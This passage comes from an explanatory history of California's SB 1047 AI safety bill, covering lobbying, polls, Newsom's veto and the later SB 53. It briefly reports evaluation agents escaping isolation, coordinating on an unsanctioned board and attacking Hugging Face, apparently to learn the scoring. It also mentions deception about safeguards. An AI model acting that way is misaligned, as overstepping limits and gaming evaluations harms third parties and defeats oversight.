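o1 complicated the dispute over open-weight models too. Mowshowitz wondered how much it had cost to turn GPT-4o into o1, assuming that was how OpenAI had built it. If the answer was "not much", then a company that published the weights of an ordinary model might in effect be publishing a reasoning model as well, as soon as others had copied the technique. SB 1047 told developers to plan for changes that other people might make after training, but it is hard to test a model for abilities that nobody yet knows how to add.

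Ord took a more reassuring view of open models, because if good answers need a lot of computing, whoever downloads the weights has to pay for it, which makes the model less useful and less dangerous. This holds for someone running the model on a large scale, but it is less reassuring in the case the bill was written for, where a small group might need good answers to only a few questions. Ord himself pointed out that users could devote enormous amounts of computing to a handful of important tasks.

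### OpenAI's committee and the Senate hearing

All of OpenAI's testing was voluntary, and the company decided for itself whether the results were good enough. Four days after releasing o1, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent committee of the board, with the power, alongside the full board, to delay a release until it was satisfied. The committee had already reviewed the safety assessment of o1.

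Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was on the committee when the company set it up in May, as Fortune (2024) reported. He was not among the four members named in September. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the others were Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Kolter was still chair when the OpenAI Foundation later appointed the AI researcher Paul Christiano to the committee.

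This made the committee more independent of OpenAI's management, but it was still part of OpenAI's board. No outsider could make it delay anything, whereas under SB 1047 the attorney general could have gone to court.

On 17 September, the day Newsom spoke at Dreamforce, a Senate subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal heard from four people with experience inside AI companies. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists them as Helen Toner, William Saunders, Margaret Mitchell and David Evan Harris. Toner had been on OpenAI's board, and Saunders had been a researcher there. Mitchell had worked at Google and Harris at Meta.

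Toner responded to the argument that the science of AI safety was too young for regulation, which House Democrats had also made against SB 1047. Hendrix (2024), in *Transcript*, records her restating it from the companies' side, saying that they did not know how their systems worked or how to stop them from causing massive harm, were under heavy pressure to move fast, and wanted the public to trust them anyway. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks immature science is a reason to do nothing, but a judge could not use it to decide what reasonable care would be. However, several of the measures Toner recommended, including transparency rules, outside audits and whistleblower protections, were also in SB 1047.

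In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) called o1 the first system to show steps toward biological weapons risk and accused OpenAI of repeatedly putting deployment ahead of rigorous testing. He also said that for long periods, weaknesses in the company's security would have let him and hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models. Saunders had resigned in February, so he had first-hand experience of the company's practices but not of the o1 tests.

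Saunders overstated one result when he told the senators that the new system had gone from failing to qualify for an international programming competition to winning a gold medal. According to OpenAI, a version of o1 with extra training in programming ranked in the 49th percentile under the competition's rules, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. It passed the gold medal score only when the company allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem.

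### Evidence since 2024

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's guess about beginners directly, in a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. The trial did not cover experts, whom o1-preview had seemed to help, or the stronger models that came later. The evidence on autonomous behavior was more worrying. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to learn how the evaluation was scored.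 California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

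## Who tried to move Newsom, and what did he decide?

Newsom had SB 1047 on his desk from 9 to 29 September. During those weeks, both sides wrote to him, called his office and recruited people he might listen to.

### The campaign for a signature

On the day the bill reached Newsom, about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement supporting it, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who had left Google; Jan Leike, a former head of safety research at OpenAI; and the head of legal at Elon Musk's xAI.

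House Democrats had told Newsom that methods for this kind of testing were in their infancy, so the bill's supporters benefited when people from inside the companies disagreed. But those who signed in support were a small, self-selected group, and some of their colleagues opposed the bill. Lukasz Kaiser of OpenAI and three Meta employees signed the *Open Letter* asking Newsom to veto it.

On 11 September, The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024) made public letters to Newsom from SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and Fund Her. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, was following 18 other AI bills that year, mostly on matters such as digital replicas and copyright. *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill* (Lovely, 2024) reports that SB 1047 was the first AI bill the union had backed that did not directly concern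 its industry.

On 17 September, ParentsTogether Action (2024), an advocacy group that says it represents more than 3 million families, wrote to Newsom that parents were always "playing catch up" with new dangers such as social media, and that this was a rare chance to act first. The same day, while Newsom was at Dreamforce, Wiener held an online press conference with youth groups, doctors and the National Organization for Women (NOW), whose site carries an account, *In Dreamforce 'stunt,' Newsom signs AI bills to rein in election misinformation*.

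The best-known appeal came on 24 September, when more than 125 actors, directors and other entertainers published an open letter. They thanked Newsom for signing the digital replica bills but said SB 1047 was "about protecting everyone". They also reminded him that they had voted for him. Among the signers, the director J.J. Abrams had given $32,400 to his 2022 campaign, and Mark Hamill and Shonda Rhimes had supported him in the 2021 recall election.

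The entertainers brought political influence rather than technical knowledge. Dean Ball complained that they disliked AI in general and that some dismissed the catastrophic risks the bill was meant to address. The comedian Adam Conover partly fits that description. In a video supporting the bill, he called much of the talk about a robot uprising "fluff", but also said the industry's billionaires were causing real risks.

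The governor's office received more than 4,000 calls about the bill in September, and a petition gathered 7,000 signatures, according to *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), by the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. These numbers are respectable for a technical bill but small for a state of nearly 40 million people. Support from large unions, including the Service Employees International Union and the state labor federation, probably mattered more to a Democratic governor.

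### The campaign for a veto

The opponents had started earlier. In August Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California (MPR News, 2024). Google published its own letters, and Meta held events in San Francisco to rally start-ups against the bill. Once three of the biggest AI companies had come out against SB 1047, it was hard to believe some opponents' earlier claim that big AI companies wanted the bill as a way to shut out smaller competitors.

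Two investment firms hired lobbyists with close ties to Newsom. Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, whose birthday party Newsom had been criticized for attending in breach of the state's COVID rules. Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, hired another for its first formal lobbying in California. Lovely, a critic of the industry, described both hires in The American Prospect and pointed out that the firms claimed to speak for "little tech" while owning stakes in OpenAI.

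Eight technology and business groups also asked Newsom for a veto in a 28 August letter, which Chamber of Progress announced in *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024). Chamber of Progress also released an AI-generated rock song with the line "veto the chains that hold us down". The California Chamber of Commerce and other business associations wrote to Newsom on 6 September, quoting his own warning at a Berkeley symposium about chasing "a shiny object". They compared the bill to holding an engine's designer responsible for every car someone might build around it. They suggested that he issue an executive order instead, or wait for a bill the following year that drew on new federal safety standards.

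The *Open Letter* had 228 entries by the evening before Dreamforce, though at least four people are listed twice. The signatories included Yann LeCun, a New York University professor and Meta's chief AI scientist, and Ion Stoica of the University of California, Berkeley. Another signatory, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, added a better argument than the petition's own. He wrote that if companies had to guess what a court would consider reasonable care, the safest course would be to copy everyone else, and nobody would risk a new approach to safety. But a court would have weighed other factors besides how a lab compared with its competitors, so a lab with unusual but well-documented methods would have had a reasonable defense.

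The most damaging opposition came from Newsom's own party. Eight California Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to him on 15 August. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) lists them as Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. They said the bill would create unnecessary economic risks with "very little public safety benefit", and that developers could not reasonably control everything users did with a model. On 16 August Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed". San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, also opposed it.

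Lovely calculated that Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna had received more than $2.7 million over their careers from leading AI companies, AI investors and the employees of both. All three represented parts of Silicon Valley, where those employees were also constituents, so the donations do not show why they opposed the bill.

Scott Alexander's account on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, calls for the same caution, because he supported the bill and relied on anonymous sources who had worked for it. He thought the most important opponent may have been Ron Conway, a billionaire investor who had helped organize the technology industry against the 2021 attempt to recall Newsom and had given $200,000 to help defeat it. Alexander believed Newsom owed Conway favors.

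A news report, *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024), also names Conway among the bill's influential opponents and says he had supported Newsom. This confirms their relationship but doesn't show that Newsom did Conway a favor. Alexander wrote only that Conway "apparently" lobbied, and he could not explain why Conway cared so much about the bill. The Hollywood letter also shows that Newsom had donors and allies on both sides.

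### Did the public want the bill?

Each side also told Newsom that voters agreed with it. Supporters mostly cited polls by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favors regulation. The Chamber of Commerce promoted a poll by the firm Bold Decision. Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024) summarizes that poll without naming a client. The results of AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) and the Chamber's poll differed so much that AIPI ran another poll in September. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* describes this AIPI poll, whose questions Dean Ball, an opponent of the bill, helped write.

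| Poll of California voters | Support | Oppose | What respondents read first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | 59% | 20% | Safety tests and liability for catastrophes, then arguments from both sides |
| Bold Decision, 9–12 August | 28% | 46% | Fines on small start-ups and companies leaving the state, with no argument for the bill |
| AIPI with Ball, 13–14 September | 62% | 25% | Protocols, audits, a state board and lawsuits, then arguments from both sides |

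Bold Decision's question was badly slanted. The firm told people that small start-ups could pay tens of millions of dollars "if they don't implement orders from state bureaucrats". Few small start-ups could have afforded a model large enough for the bill to cover. The question also described a new regulatory agency, which was still in the bill at the time. Wiener dropped the agency three days after the interviews ended, but the Chamber was still promoting the result before the final votes.

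The September poll is the most trustworthy of the three because an opponent helped word it. It found majority support among Democrats, independents and Republicans. The gap between support and opposition was almost the same as in July, so AIPI's earlier wording had not distorted the answer much. But the poll does not show that Californians felt strongly about SB 1047. Most had probably never thought about it before the pollster asked, an objection Mowshowitz accepted. A governor could veto the bill without many voters holding it against him.

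### What Newsom wrote

Newsom vetoed the bill on Sunday 29 September, a day before the deadline. His main objection was that SB 1047 covered models based on the cost and amount of computing used to train them rather than their actual risks. He wrote that small, specialized models might be as dangerous or more so, and that a law covering only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security".

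He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a model was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Suppose a hospital uses a small model to help choose treatments, while a shop uses a very large one to answer questions about deliveries. SB 1047 would have put duties on the developer of the shop's model but not on the developer of the hospital's, even though a mistake about treatment could do more harm.

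But SB 1047 was about mass casualties and attacks on infrastructure, and the shop's use of the model hardly matters for those harms, because if the large model can help design a pathogen, somebody else can use it for that. Alexander doubted that al-Qaeda would comply with California's rules on use, and Newsom did not address that problem in his message. Newsom also exaggerated when he wrote that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions". The bill would have required the developer to test and secure the model, but the shop would have had no duties for using it to answer customers.

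His point about small models was stronger, particularly after o1 showed that a model could gain ability without a much larger initial training run. Developers were also learning to train small models on the output of large ones, which passes on some of the large models' abilities. This was a good reason to cover more models or review the threshold often. It justified leaving the largest models without any rules only if the false sense of security would have done more harm than the bill prevented, and Newsom gave no evidence that it would.

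Newsom asked for regulation based on "empirical evidence and science" and rejected a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, meaning a study of how their abilities were developing. His examples of the right approach were work by the federal AI Safety Institute and his own administration's analyses of threats to infrastructure. He did not say what findings would justify a law like SB 1047.

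Newsom agreed with Wiener that some law was needed. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that the state might have to act alone if Congress did not act. He thus rejected the position of Lofgren and the Chamber of Commerce, who had told him that the federal government should take the lead.

Much of Newsom's veto message matched his remarks at Dreamforce on 17 September, where he had spoken about California's lead in the industry, demonstrable as opposed to hypothetical risks, and narrower bills he preferred. The argument about small models and false security was new. The message did not mention the chilling effect on open-source developers, which had been his most specific complaint at Dreamforce.

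### Did he mean it?

Mowshowitz did not believe Newsom's new argument. Two weeks earlier Newsom had worried that the bill would hurt small developers, and now he was complaining that it left them out. Mowshowitz asked whether a lower threshold would have made Newsom more likely to sign, and answered "Of course not." He thought the real reason was fear of harming the industry, successful lobbying, Newsom's presidential ambitions, or some mixture.

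Wiener made a similar criticism in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, writing that according to Newsom the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". He called any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" and said he would have welcomed the governor's input while there was still time to change the text. In KQED's *California Blinks*, he said Newsom's office had not engaged with his own while the bill was going through the Legislature, when Newsom could have asked for it to cover smaller models.

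Alexander went further and doubted that anyone held Newsom's stated view. That was wrong, or at least careless. The Chamber of Commerce had told Newsom on 6 September that the bill was "simultaneously overly broad and too narrow", because cheaper and more efficient models could cause critical harms "unchecked". But the Chamber made this point briefly, near the end of a letter in which it mostly complained that the bill did too much.

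Newsom probably did believe that training cost was a crude measure of danger, but that belief probably wasn't the deciding reason. Political scientist Thad Kousser offered KQED a simpler explanation than favors or ambition. Newsom could not predict how the bill would affect the industry, many people in the industry were telling him the bill was dangerous, and a veto may have seemed safer.

Those who welcomed the veto disagreed about what it meant. The House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI Bill* (2024) repeated Lofgren's view that rules should rest on empirical data and come from the federal government. Her committee had recently advanced nine AI bills, but none was comparable to SB 1047, and all had uncertain prospects in the full House. Pelosi thanked Newsom for helping small entrepreneurs and academics,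 though he had just written that small models might need regulating too.

The AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng wrote "We won!" in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*. Ng had long argued that governments should regulate applications of AI, not the underlying technology, and he considered the bill's safety measures theater based on speculative risks. He credited the result to many people, including Marc Andreessen, Y Combinator's Garry Tan and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, whose institute, he said, had "connected with politicians".

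Mowshowitz warned such opponents that they might regret defeating the bill. He argued that rules on each use of AI would apply to the hospitals, shops and start-ups that SB 1047 did not cover, and would do little about the most dangerous models. Ball shared his worry about the burden on ordinary businesses.

### From the veto to SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Li would help lead a group of experts advising California on safeguards for AI. The other leaders were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. They were to produce the kind of empirical analysis Newsom had found missing from SB 1047, according to *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024). Supporters of the bill were suspicious because Li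 had publicly opposed it and Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her start-up.

The group's final report, published on 17 June 2025, did not bear out their fears. The experts did not endorse a particular bill but recommended an approach they called "trust, but verify". They also wrote that evidence that AI contributes to weapons risks and loss of control had grown since their March draft.

Wiener drew on the report for a new bill, SB 53. *What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, describes the bill as putting the companies' voluntary safety commitments into law. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, according to the signing message cited in Matsui (2025). It has been in force since January 2026.

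| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety protocol | Published with redactions | Published with redactions |
| Serious incidents | Reported to the attorney general within 72 hours | Reported to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | Yes |
| CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups | Yes | Yes |
| Duty of reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Yes | No |
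| Yearly outside audits | From 2026 | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No |
| Checks on cloud customers | Yes | No |

SB 53 kept most of SB 1047's transparency requirements but dropped most of its liability provisions. The attorney general can seek penalties from a company that breaks the law's rules, such as the duty to publish a protocol, but the law creates no new liability for harm that a model causes. Dropping those provisions removed the main reason a company might have had to withhold an open-weight model, and also the legal pressure to do more than its own protocol promised.

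Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 explicitly requires a developer to report when its routine tests find a model giving deceptive information about how well its safeguards work, if the deception materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. Apollo's experiments with o1-preview had looked for a related kind of deception.

Despite Newsom's objection to judging models by their size, SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in SB 1047. It puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Mowshowitz had feared a law that regulated how AI is used. SB 53 regulates models instead, though it is much weaker than he wanted.

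New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, the RAISE Act (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026) and SB 315, which both take effect at the start of 2027. SB 315 will require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).
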